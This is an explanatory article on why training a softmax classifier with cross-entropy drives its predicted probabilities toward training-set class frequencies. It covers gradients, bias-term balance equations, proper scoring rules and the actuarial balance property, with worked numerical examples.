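# Why softmax cross-entropy training drives a classifier's outputs toward the class frequencies of its training data

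## What a softmax classifier computes and how it is trained

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a stretch of text, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers give a probability for every class. They usually compute these probabilities with a function called softmax and are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that scores the probabilities against the correct answers. Cho (2025) describes cross-entropy in the lecture notes *Machine Learning* as more or less the standard choice for neural networks. Training with softmax and cross-entropy pulls the classifier's probabilities toward the frequencies of the classes in the training data. If 90 per cent of the training emails are legitimate and the classifier has no information that separates one email from another, it learns to give every email a 90 per cent chance of being legitimate. With better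 information, its probabilities can match the class frequencies within narrower groups of emails, and how narrow depends on what the model can do with its input.

### From scores to probabilities

Training starts from N examples, each consisting of an input x and a label, which is the class recorded as correct for that input. K is the number of classes. A spam filter has K = 2, and a classifier that sorts product photos into ten kinds of clothing has K = 10.

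For each input, the model computes K numbers called logits, z_1 to z_K, one per class. A logit can be any real number, and a higher logit makes its class more probable. In softmax regression, the simplest such model, z_k is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant b_k, the bias term of class k. The last layer of a deep network usually has the same form, applied to the output of the earlier layers. The bias term is the only part of the logit that does not depend on the input, so raising b_k makes class k more probable for every input.

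Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which a model classifies a picture as a cat, a chicken or a dog. The logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to 13.09. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. Softmax probabilities are always positive and sum to one, and the class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. Bridle chose the name around 1990, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, because the function is a smooth version of picking the maximum.

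Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 5 to all three logits above, for example, multiplies each exponential and the sum in the denominator by exp(5), about 148, and the factors cancel. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and z_i − z_j is the logarithm of the ratio p_i / p_j. Chicken's logit exceeds cat's by 1.2, and exp(1.2) is about 3.3, so the model gives chicken about 3.3 times the probability of cat.

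A set of probabilities therefore determines the logits only up to a shared constant. A model that should output 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 can do so with logits log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1, or with 100 added to each. Any statement that a trained logit "equals the log of the class frequency" means that they are equal up to such a constant.

### The loss

To compare the label with the predicted probabilities, we usually write it as a one-hot label, a list y of K entries with 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. For the chicken picture, y = (0, 1, 0). This list is itself a probability distribution, with all its weight on one class, so it makes sense to subtract it from p. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is exactly p − y. Numbering the classes 1 to K and treating the number as a quantity works badly because the order is arbitrary. If T-shirt is 1, trouser is 2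 and ankle boot is 10, a squared-error loss would penalize confusing a T-shirt with an ankle boot 81 times as much as confusing it with a trouser, only because of the numbering.

Cross-entropy compares the two:

loss = −(y_1 log p_1 + y_2 log p_2 + … + y_K log p_K)

Since y is zero except at the correct class c, only that class's term remains, and the loss is −log p_c, where log is the natural logarithm. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The probabilities of the wrong classes affect the loss only through their sum, which is 1 − p_c.

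The logarithm in the cross-entropy loss has a statistical justification. Suppose a model gives the correct classes of three photos the probabilities 0.69, 0.5 and 0.1. If the examples are independent, the probability that the model assigns to the whole set of labels is the product, 0.0345. This is called the likelihood, and the method of maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make it as large as possible. Because products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The best parameters stay the same because the logarithm increases with its argument. Changing the sign then gives a quantity to minimise. For the three photos it is 0.37 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.37, which is both −log 0.0345 and the sum of the three cross-entropy losses. Minimising cross-entropy is therefore the same as maximising likelihood, and many authors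 call the loss the negative log-likelihood. Bridle gives a more concrete interpretation. If the classifier drew each class at random according to its probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one, the likelihood would be the chance of drawing every training label correctly. A model that maximises this chance has to assign probabilities that reflect how the labels are distributed.

### Gradient descent and stationary points

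Training means choosing the model's parameters θ, which are all its weights and bias terms, to make the average loss L(θ) over the N examples small. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with θ, so we can work out which small changes to θ would reduce it. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, doesn't provide this information because a tiny change in θ usually leaves every answer the same.

The gradient is a list containing the slope of L with respect to each parameter. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) compare gradient descent to hiking down a canyon by repeatedly finding the direction in which the ground falls most steeply and taking a step that way. Each step replaces θ with θ minus η times the gradient, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Too large a rate overshoots the minimum and too small a rate takes very long to reach it, so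 it is common to begin with a larger rate and lower it over time.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through all N examples for every step, which is impractical when N is in the millions or billions. Practitioners instead estimate the gradient from a mini-batch, a random group of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy, partly because class frequencies vary between batches. A class that makes up 1 per cent of the data appears about five times in a batch of 512 on average, but some batches contain two examples of it and others eight. With a fixed learning rate, this noise keeps the parameters fluctuating even near a minimum of the loss. Statements about class frequencies in trained models therefore refer to the average over the data, not to any single batch.

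A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the average loss is zero, so gradient descent on the full dataset would stop there. In softmax regression, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so every stationary point minimizes it. The loss of a network with several layers is not convex, and it can have local minima where the loss is not the lowest possible, or stationary points that are not minima at all. An equation that holds at every stationary point therefore applies to more networks than one that holds only where the loss is lowest.

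Training does not always reach a stationary point, because some problems have none and people often stop training early. Dive into Deep Learning notes that if a softmax regression can classify every training example correctly, multiplying all its parameters by ever larger factors keeps lowering the loss toward zero, and the probabilities drift toward 0 and 1 without settling. Jurafsky and Martin say people usually stop training when the gradient is close enough to zero or when the loss on held-out data begins to rise. A network stopped because its held-out loss rose may be some way from any stationary point, so an argument that assumes a zero gradient holds only approximately for it.

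### Language models as classifiers

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is also a softmax classifier. Its input x is the text so far, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and pieces of words and typically number in the tens of thousands. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

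The training text supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them by hand. The correct class at each position is the next token, written as a one-hot label over the vocabulary, and the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave to that token. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous collections of text, averages this loss over all positions. Instruction tuning, which then teaches the model to carry out requests, also uses cross-entropy. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the last stage trains the model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, using reinforcement learning or a similar reward-based method. The cross-entropy argument does not directly apply to that part of a chatbot's training.

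### What it can mean for outputs to match frequencies

The class frequencies, written π, are the shares of the training examples that carry each label. If 300 of 1,000 photos have the label "coat", then π_k for coats is 0.3. The conditional frequencies, written q(k|x), are the shares of each label among the examples with the same input x. They matter because identical inputs can have different labels. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh point out that no model can always predict such noisy labels correctly. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a blurry photo that is 60 per cent likely to be a shirt and 40 per cent likely to be a T-shirt.

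Extend that example to a dataset of ten examples with only two distinct photos. Photo A occurs five times, with the label "shirt" three times and "T-shirt" twice. Photo B also occurs five times, with "shirt" once and "T-shirt" four times. So q(shirt|A) is 0.6, q(shirt|B) is 0.2, and four labels in ten are "shirt", which makes π for shirts 0.4. Here are three models one might fit to this data:

| Model | Probability of "shirt" for A | Probability of "shirt" for B | Average over the data | Average loss |
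|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the photo | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| Has the two photos the wrong way round | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.945 |
| Gives each photo its own frequency | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.587 |

All three produce "shirt" with an average probability of 0.4, so the outputs of each match the class frequencies, though in a different sense each time.

For the model that ignores the photo, this means the output is π for every input. This is the best a constant model (one that gives the same probabilities for every input) can do.

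Matching on average is a weaker condition, requiring only that the predicted probabilities of class k, averaged over all N training examples, equal π_k. The model that swaps the two photos meets this condition but gets both wrong, and its loss is well above that of the model that ignores its input. An average match is therefore no evidence that a classifier has learned anything about individual inputs.

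A model matches input by input if p_k equals q(k|x) for each x in the training data. Such a model also matches on average, because averaging the conditional frequencies over the dataset gives the class frequencies. A model can match on average without matching input by input, as the swapped photos show. Matching input by input also differs from calibration, which groups predictions by the probability the model gave rather than by input.

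Real image collections rarely contain the same photo twice. When an input occurs once, q(k|x) is its one-hot label, and a model that matches it gives that label a probability of one, even if the picture is ambiguous. Short stretches of text recur, often thousands of times with different continuations, so their q(k|x) spreads probability over many tokens.

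## The gradient of the loss and the point where it vanishes

### The gradient on one example

The loss on an example is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Substituting the softmax formula for p_c gives the logarithm of a fraction, which splits into a difference:

loss = −z_c + log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The second term, called log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the maximum. It always exceeds the largest logit, but by at most log K. For the chicken picture this term is log 13.09, or 2.57, and the loss is 2.57 − 2.2 = 0.37, as before. The loss is therefore roughly the gap between the largest logit and the correct one, plus a small amount from the other logits.

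The gradient comes from differentiating both terms with respect to each logit z_k. The slope of −z_c is −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, which is exactly −y_k. For the other term, let S stand for the sum of the exponentials. The slope of log S is 1/S times the slope of S. Only one part of S depends on z_k, namely exp(z_k), and the exponential is its own derivative. So the slope of log S is exp(z_k)/S, which is p_k. Adding the two slopes gives

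slope of the loss with respect to z_k = p_k − y_k

or p − y for the whole list.

For the chicken picture the gradient is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). A step of gradient descent raises the chicken logit by 0.31 times the learning rate and lowers the cat and dog logits by 0.21 and 0.10 times the learning rate. In general, the step raises the correct class's logit by 1 − p_c and lowers every other logit by that class's probability, each multiplied by the learning rate. If the picture had shown a dog, the gradient would have been (0.21, 0.69, −0.90), and most of the decrease would have been in the chicken logit, because chicken wrongly held most of the probability. In a network with several layers, backpropagation (the chain rule applied layer by layer) uses these K numbers to compute the gradients for all the earlier weights.

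The entries of the gradient sum to zero because the probabilities and the label entries each sum to one. A gradient step on the logits therefore never changes their sum. No entry of the gradient can exceed 1 in size, although the loss has no upper limit.

The result is this simple because the logarithm cancels the flatness of softmax when p_c is close to zero. The slope of p_c with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c), which shrinks with p_c. The slope of −log p_c with respect to p_c is −1/p_c, which grows as fast as the other shrinks, so their product is −(1 − p_c). If the loss were 1 − p_c, without the logarithm, a model that gave the correct class a probability of 0.001 would get a gradient of magnitude only about 0.001 on that logit, compared with 0.999 under cross-entropy. Bridle derived the same difference between output and one-hot target, and called softmax and the logarithmic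 score "natural partners" because of it.

Dive into Deep Learning points out that linear regression with a squared-error loss has a gradient of the same form, prediction minus observation. The best constant prediction in that regression is the average of the observed values. For a classifier, the observed values are one-hot labels, and their average is the list of class frequencies.

### The average over a dataset

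To see this in detail, take the constant model, whose only parameters are K logits, one per class. Over a dataset of N examples, the gradient on each example is p − y, and p is the same every time. Only y varies. Entry k of the average label is the number of examples of class k divided by N, which is π_k. Hence

average gradient = p − π

The gradient is zero exactly when the predicted probability p_k equals the class frequency π_k for every class. The logits at that point are log π_k plus any shared constant. Gradient descent steps don't change the sum of the logits, so the starting logits determine the constant. If the logits start at zero, they still sum to zero at the end.

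This assumes that every example counts equally in the average and that the training objective is the cross-entropy alone. If training shows some examples more often than others, π is the share of each class among the examples shown, counting repeats.

Yadav, Xie and Li (2026), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, study this constant model under the name "softmax unigram model". They began with a one-layer transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and froze everything except the last layer, which computes the logits. They then removed the attention layer, so that the model received only the current token, and gave every token the same internal representation. The remaining model could learn only how often each token occurs. With plain mini-batch gradient descent, its loss levelled off above the lowest achievable value. They attribute this to slow progress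 on rare tokens.

Their analysis also describes the noise in mini-batch training exactly. For the constant model, the gradient from a mini-batch is p minus the class frequencies in that batch. The error is therefore the difference between the batch's frequencies and the dataset's, and it does not depend on the current logits. The error vector's average length is at most one over the square root of the batch size, or about 0.044 for 512 examples. Even at p = π, a single batch almost always gives a nonzero gradient, though the average over batches is zero.

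### Seventy shirts, twenty coats and ten bags

Suppose a dataset has 100 photos, of which 70 show shirts, 20 show coats and 10 show bags, and we train a constant model on it. All logits start at zero, so each class has a probability of 1/3 and the loss is log 3, or 1.099. The average gradient is

(0.333 − 0.7, 0.333 − 0.2, 0.333 − 0.1) = (−0.367, 0.133, 0.233)

One step with a learning rate of 1 takes the logits to 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233, and softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.464, 0.281 and 0.255. Repeating the step gives the following sequence:

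| Steps taken | Shirt | Coat | Bag | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.281 | 0.255 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.552 | 0.244 | 0.205 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 0.658 | 0.199 | 0.142 | 0.810 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.192 | 0.116 | 0.803 |
| Stationary point | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.802 |

The probability of coats starts too high, falls slightly below its target of 0.2 by the fifth step, and then climbs back. It falls too far because the probability of bags is still too high and softmax makes the three probabilities sum to 1. The logits end at about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88, which are log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1 with 1.42 added to each.

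No single photo pulls toward these numbers. A photo of a shirt pulls toward a probability of 1 for "shirt" and 0 for the rest, and it goes on doing so however high the probability of "shirt" already is. If the dataset held nothing else, the model would drift toward certainty. A photo of a bag pulls just as single-mindedly toward "bag". At the stationary point these pulls are all still there, and they add up to zero. Each shirt photo pushes the shirt logit up by 0.3, the coat logit down by 0.2 and the bag logit down by 0.1. Each bag photo pushes its own logit up by 0.9, three times as hard, but there are only ten of them. The totals over the dataset are:

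| Photos | Push on the shirt logit | Push on the coat logit | Push on the bag logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 shirts | +21 | −14 | −7 |
| 20 coats | −14 | +16 | −2 |
| 10 bags | −7 | −2 | +9 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same calculation works for any class and any probabilities. Examples of class k make up a share π_k of the data, and each pushes z_k up by 1 − p_k. The other examples make up 1 − π_k, and each pushes z_k down by p_k. The net push is π_k(1 − p_k) − (1 − π_k)p_k, which simplifies to π_k − p_k. It is upward when p_k is below π_k and downward when p_k is above it. As p_k rises, the upward pushes weaken and the downward pushes strengthen, and they cancel when p_k equals π_k.

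### Why there is only one minimum

For the constant model, the curvature of the loss shows that the gradient vanishes at only one point, and that this point is a minimum rather than a maximum or a saddle.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, describes the curvature of the loss. Since y does not depend on the logits, differentiating the gradient p − y gives diag(p) − pp^T, a K-by-K matrix with p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k elsewhere. For the photos at the stationary point, its rows are (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09), which are the numbers in the table of pushes divided by 100.

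Now move the logits in some direction v, changing each z_k at the rate v_k. The curvature of the loss along that direction is

(p_1 v_1² + … + p_K v_K²) − (p_1 v_1 + … + p_K v_K)²

This is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance of v_k when class k is drawn with probability p_k. A variance is never negative, so the matrix is positive semidefinite and the loss is convex in the logits. Because softmax gives every class some probability, the variance is zero only if all the v_k are equal. Moving in that direction adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) express this in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* by saying that the matrix has rank K − 1 and that only shared shifts of the logits lie in its null space.

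Suppose two different lists of logits both minimise the loss. Because the loss is convex, it must be constant along the straight line between them. The loss is constant along a line only when moving along it adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Infinitely many lists of logits therefore minimise the loss, and they all give the same probabilities, π.

The constant model's loss is convex in its parameters because those parameters are the logits. Pu and colleagues note that this convexity does not extend to the full set of weights in a deep network, where the logits depend on the weights in a complicated way.

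### Entropy plus a penalty for being wrong

There is another route to the same conclusion, which needs no derivatives and also says how low the loss can go. The constant model's average loss is −log p_1 on a share π_1 of the examples, −log p_2 on a share π_2, and so on:

average loss = −(π_1 log p_1 + … + π_K log p_K)

Subtracting and adding the same sum with π in place of p inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

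average loss = H(π) + KL(π‖p)

The first part, H(π) = −(π_1 log π_1 + … + π_K log π_K), is the entropy of the class frequencies. It measures how unpredictable the label is to someone who knows only the frequencies. It is 0 if every example has the same label and log K if all classes are equally common. It does not depend on the model. The second part, the sum over classes of π_k log(π_k / p_k), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the extra loss from predicting p when the frequencies are π.

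The divergence is never negative, but individual terms of that sum can be, which makes the fact less than obvious. Yadav and colleagues rewrite it so that it becomes plain. They add p_k − π_k to the term for each class. Over all classes these additions cancel, since p and π both sum to one, so the total stays the same. Each term is now

π_k log(π_k / p_k) − π_k + p_k

The divergence KL(π ‖ p) is the sum over classes of π_k log(π_k/p_k) − π_k + p_k, since the π_k and the p_k each sum to 1. Because log t is at least 1 − 1/t for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1, each term is zero when p_k = π_k and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore zero only if p_k = π_k for every class.

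For the photos, the entropy is 0.802, which is why the loss in the example stopped there. The uniform starting point had a loss of 1.099, and the difference of 0.297 is the divergence. Shirts account for 0.153 of it, bags for 0.113 and coats, whose frequency was nearest to a third, for 0.031. An overconfident model can have a higher loss than the uniform one. If a model gave shirts 0.98 and the other two classes 0.01 each, it would correctly identify the most common class, but its average loss would be 1.396.

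A classifier whose average training loss is at or above the entropy H(π) does no better than one that outputs the class frequencies for every input. In the ten-photo dataset of shirts and T-shirts, with frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6, that threshold is 0.673.

### Classes that never occur

If class k has no training examples, the loss has no stationary point, because the class's frequency is 0 and softmax can't output 0 for any finite logit. The average gradient for that class's logit is p_k, which is always positive, so every step lowers the logit. These decreases get smaller as p_k shrinks, and once the other classes have settled, p_k falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps. The loss approaches H(π) without reaching it.

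If a class never occurs in the training data, its predicted probability still approaches its frequency, which is zero. Its logit, however, keeps falling and has no final value. How far it has fallen depends on how long training ran and how large the steps were, not on any property of the class. This matters for language models, whose vocabulary can contain tokens that never occur in the training text.

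### Strictly proper losses

Much of this was known before neural networks, in the study of forecasting. If a weather service pays forecasters by score, the score should give a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70 per cent no reason to announce any other number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first trying, in 1950, to devise a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. In the standard modern treatment, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

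Suppose the classes occur with probabilities q and the prediction is p. A loss is *proper* if p = q minimises its expected value, and *strictly proper* if no other prediction does. Gneiting and Raftery state the same condition with the inequality reversed, because they treat scores as rewards to maximise. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, which follows from the entropy-plus-divergence split with q in place of π.

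The definition rules out some losses that look reasonable. This table gives the expected loss on the 70/20/10 photos for three predictions:

| Loss on one example | Predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Predict (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Predict (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_c | 0.802 | 1.003 | infinite |
| Squared error between p and the one-hot label | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 if the most probable class is wrong, else 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
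| One minus the probability of the correct class | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

Squared error, which is Brier's score, is also strictly proper, so its lowest value is at the true frequencies. The error rate is proper but not strictly so. It is lowest at the true frequencies but equally low at any other prediction that puts shirts first, so minimizing it doesn't require getting the probabilities right. The last loss isn't proper. Its best prediction is complete certainty about the most common class, and training would push a model toward that prediction. Gneiting and Raftery make the same objection to the linear score, which they describe as intuitively appealing and which rewards a forecaster with the probability given to what happened.

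Matching frequencies is thus not peculiar to cross-entropy. But with three or more classes, the logarithm is essentially the only smooth loss that does this using only the probability of the correct class. Suppose the loss is a smooth function f(p_c). For the expected loss to be lowest at p = π, shifting a little probability from one class to another must make no difference there to first order, so π_k f′(π_k) must be the same for every class. With three or more classes, this can hold for all frequencies only if t f′(t) is constant, which makes f a negative multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 theorem of Bernardo's to the same effect for forecasts of continuous quantities. The restriction doesn't apply to squared error, which also depends on the individual probabilities of the wrong classes.

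A picture due to McCarthy and Savage, whose theorem Gneiting and Raftery make rigorous, covers all proper losses. With two classes, the entropy H(q), plotted against the share q of the first class, is an arch that is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.693 in the middle. For a fixed prediction p, the expected loss, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is a straight line in q that touches the arch at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the prediction equals the true share. If a model predicts 0.5 when the true share is 0.9, the line is at 0.693 and the arch at 0.325, and the gap of 0.368 is the divergence. Every strictly proper loss has an arch of this kind, with its own shape, provided the expected loss is finite when the prediction equals the true share. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that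 the expected loss and the divergence differ by a term that depends only on the target, so training to minimise one also minimises the other.

Strict propriety extends the result for the constant model in two ways. It concerns only probabilities, so it doesn't depend on softmax or on how a model produces its output. It also holds for any target q, including the class shares in the wider population from which the training examples came. Training, however, minimises the average loss on the sample, which is lowest at the sample's frequencies. Waghmare and Ziegel describe this as a way of estimating the population's distribution, with maximum likelihood as the special case that uses the logarithmic score. The estimate therefore includes any sampling error. If 70 per cent of a population of photos show shirts, the share in a random sample of 100 will typically be off by four or five percentage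 points, and the constant model will reproduce the sample's share.

Strict propriety does not determine which prediction a model reaches when it cannot output q. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. In the table, the predictions (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (1, 0, 0) have the same squared error, but cross-entropy is finite for the first and infinite for the second. The constant model can always output q when every class occurs, because its K logits are free. A model that computes its logits from an input with a limited set of weights often cannot match the frequencies exactly, and the choice of loss then affects which imperfect forecast it reaches.

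## Matching class frequencies on average in models that see the input

Unlike the constant model, a practical classifier computes its logits from the input, so its probabilities vary between examples and may not match the label frequencies for any particular input. But if every class has its own bias term, the predicted probability of class k, averaged over the training data, still equals π_k at any stationary point.

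### The gradient on a bias term

The last layer of a typical classifier computes

z_k = w_k1 h_1 + w_k2 h_2 + … + b_k

where h_1, h_2 and so on are the features that the layer receives and the w's are weights. Raising b_k by a small amount raises z_k by the same amount on every example. The slope of the loss with respect to b_k is therefore the same as its slope with respect to z_k, which is p_k − y_k. Averaging over the dataset gives

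average gradient on b_k = (average of p_k over the data) − π_k

The derivative of the average loss with respect to the output bias for class k is zero exactly when the average predicted probability of class k equals its frequency in the training data. The derivation doesn't depend on how good the features are, so the result also holds for a badly designed network, and at a saddle point or a poor local minimum as well as at the best solution.

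The model that mixed up the photos of the shirt and the T-shirt meets this condition. The gradient on its biases is zero, so training only the biases would not change it. Correcting it requires changing its other parameters.

If we hold the features and weights fixed, the loss is convex in the biases, for the same reason that the constant model's loss is convex in its logits. When every class occurs in the data, exactly one set of biases, up to a shared constant, makes the average predicted probability of each class match its frequency. We can therefore make a finished classifier match on average by adjusting only its biases.

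Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses for Deep Neural Networks*, derived the condition for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. They wrote it as a balance between two sums:

(sum of 1 − p_k over the examples of class k) = (sum of p_k over all other examples)

The left side is the probability that other classes receive on examples of class k, and the right side is the probability that class k receives on examples of other classes. These are the upward and downward pushes from the shirts, coats and bags example, but their size now varies from photo to photo. Li and colleagues add that the equation still holds with a penalty on large weights, as long as the penalty does not apply to the biases.

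Suppose there are two classes, and class A has ten times as many examples as class B. The equation then implies that the average probability the network gives to B on A's examples is a tenth of the average probability it gives to A on B's examples. The second average is below 1, so the first is below 0.1, and A's examples get an average probability above 0.9 for the correct class, however little the network has learned. The equation sets no such minimum for class B. If A's examples average 0.98, B's average 0.8, but if A's average 0.92, B's average only 0.2, and the network probably misclassifies most of them.

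Li and colleagues checked this relation on simulated data with a ten-to-one imbalance, where the ratio of the two average errors should be 10. Over 100 runs, the mean ratio was 10.05 for logistic regression and 10.12 for a small neural network, with standard deviations of 1.13 and 0.67. A fully converged logistic regression always gives exactly 10 on its training data, so the spread probably comes from measuring the ratio on test data, where the relation is only approximate.

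The equations determine much less when there are more classes. With ten classes, there are 90 average probabilities of mistaking one class for another, and the biases supply only nine independent equations. These fix the total probability each class receives, but not how that total is divided among the examples.

### Features and groups

Raising the weight w_kj by a small amount raises z_k by that amount times the feature h_j, so the slope of the loss with respect to w_kj is (p_k − y_k)h_j. At a stationary point of a softmax regression without penalties, this slope averages to zero for every class and every feature, so the average of h_j p_k equals the average of h_j y_k.

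Suppose a spam filter has a feature that counts exclamation marks, and the spam in its training data contains 5,000 of them. For each training email, legitimate or spam, we can multiply the count by the filter's probability that the email is spam. In a fully trained filter, these products add up to 5,000.

The equation is most useful for an indicator feature, which is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. Only the group's members then contribute to the average, so their average prediction equals the class frequency within the group. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training emails come from unknown senders and 120 of those are spam. A softmax regression with an indicator for unknown senders gives these 200 emails an average spam probability of 0.6. If the dataset contains 200 spam emails in all, the bias equation implies that the average for known senders is 80 out of 800, or 0.1.

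This applies to each group that has an indicator, but not to the overlaps between groups. A filter with one indicator for unknown senders and another for attachments matches the spam rate in both groups. It can be far off for emails with attachments from unknown senders, unless that combination has its own indicator.

The same equations hold for the last layer of a deep network, with the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features. They are harder to use because the network learns those features during training, and the features rarely correspond to a group of inputs that anyone can name. Many training recipes also penalise large weights, which changes the weight equations but not the bias equation.

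A bias is equivalent to a weight on a feature that equals 1 for every example. A model without biases therefore still matches the class frequencies on average if some weighted sum of its features is a nonzero constant, as with seven indicators for the days of the week, which always add up to 1. Otherwise, the match is not guaranteed. Some language models, including GPT-2, have no biases in their output layer, so the bias argument does not show that their average prediction for each token equals the token's frequency.

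### Right on average and wrong at every input

A dataset with three possible inputs, −1, 0 and 1, shows how far apart the average and the individual predictions can be. The inputs are equally common. The share of positive labels is 0.1 at −1, 0.7 at 0, and 0.1 at 1, which makes 0.3 overall. We fit a logistic model, the two-class form of softmax regression, in which the probability of a positive label is

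p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wx + b)))

The examples at x = 0 drop out of the equation for the weight w because they are multiplied by x. The equation reduces to p(1) − 0.1 = p(−1) − 0.1, so the model must give the same probability at both ends. A logistic function of x either rises throughout, falls throughout or is flat, so w must be zero. The model then predicts the same probability for every input, which the bias equation sets to 0.3. Because the loss is convex, no other weight and bias give a lower loss.

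Without a bias, the weight is zero for the same reason, so the model outputs 1/(1 + exp(0)) = 0.5 for every input.

| Input | True share of positives | Prediction with a bias | Prediction without a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average loss | 0.420 (lowest possible) | 0.611 | 0.693 |

The average prediction of the model with a bias matches the class frequencies, but its prediction at every input is wrong. Even the best fit for a model of this form makes the same predictions as the constant model. Without a bias, the average prediction doesn't match the class frequencies either.

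Adding x² as a second feature lets the model with a bias lower its prediction at both ends and match 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 exactly. The model without a bias also reaches 0.1 at both ends, but at x = 0 every feature is zero, so its prediction stays at 0.5. Its average prediction was too high before, and is now 0.233, below the class frequency of 0.3.

### Score equations and the balance property

Statisticians knew these equations long before deep learning. In *Generalized Linear Models*, Nelder and Wedderburn (1972) described a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression, and a single method for fitting them all by maximum likelihood. Fitting finds the coefficients where the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Statisticians call this slope the score, and they call the equations that set it to zero the score equations.

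In logistic regression, the weighted sum of the features is the log of the odds, which is the natural parameter of the outcome's distribution. Nelder and Wedderburn showed that when a model has this form, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the same total of feature times outcome for the fitted outcomes as for the observed ones, for every feature. They note that for a categorical variable, this makes the fitted total in each category equal to the observed total. They also describe how Fisher relied on this property in 1949 when he analysed 16 measurements of cows' reactions to tuberculin. He worked out approximate estimates by hand, then checked that the fitted totals were close to the observed ones.

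Actuaries call the match over the whole dataset the balance property. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) defines it as equality between the weighted sum of the fitted values and the weighted sum of the observed ones. An insurer needs it because prices that are slightly too low on every policy add up to a large loss, however well the model ranks customers by risk. *The balance property in neural network modelling* (Wüthrich, 2021) notes that the property holds even when the model is completely wrong for the data. Its example is a French motor insurance dataset with 610,212 policies for fitting, of which 5.007 per cent had at least one claim. A logistic regression with an intercept (the statistician's name for a bias) gives those policies an average claim probability of 5.007 per cent, whether or not its other coefficients make sense.

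The property concerns only the data used for fitting, and the following year's claims will generally add up to a different total. In another paper called *The Balance Property*, Denuit, Robert and Wüthrich (2026) describe it as a "global calibration constraint". This is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, which concerns each level of predicted probability separately.

The property also depends on pairing the loss with the right output function. Wüthrich's 2026 note shows that with other pairings, each difference between prediction and outcome is multiplied by a factor that depends on the prediction. The differences then sum to zero only after this weighting, and generally not without it. For a two-class model trained with squared error, the factor is p(1 − p), which gives most weight to predictions near 0.5.

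Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the share of positive examples is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The model's logit for the second input is always 1 higher than for the first, and we can adjust only the bias. Minimizing cross-entropy gives an average prediction of 0.300, which is the true share, while minimizing squared error gives 0.318. Both losses are strictly proper, and both would bring a constant model to 0.3. Their average predictions can differ when the model sees the input but can't match the frequency for every input.

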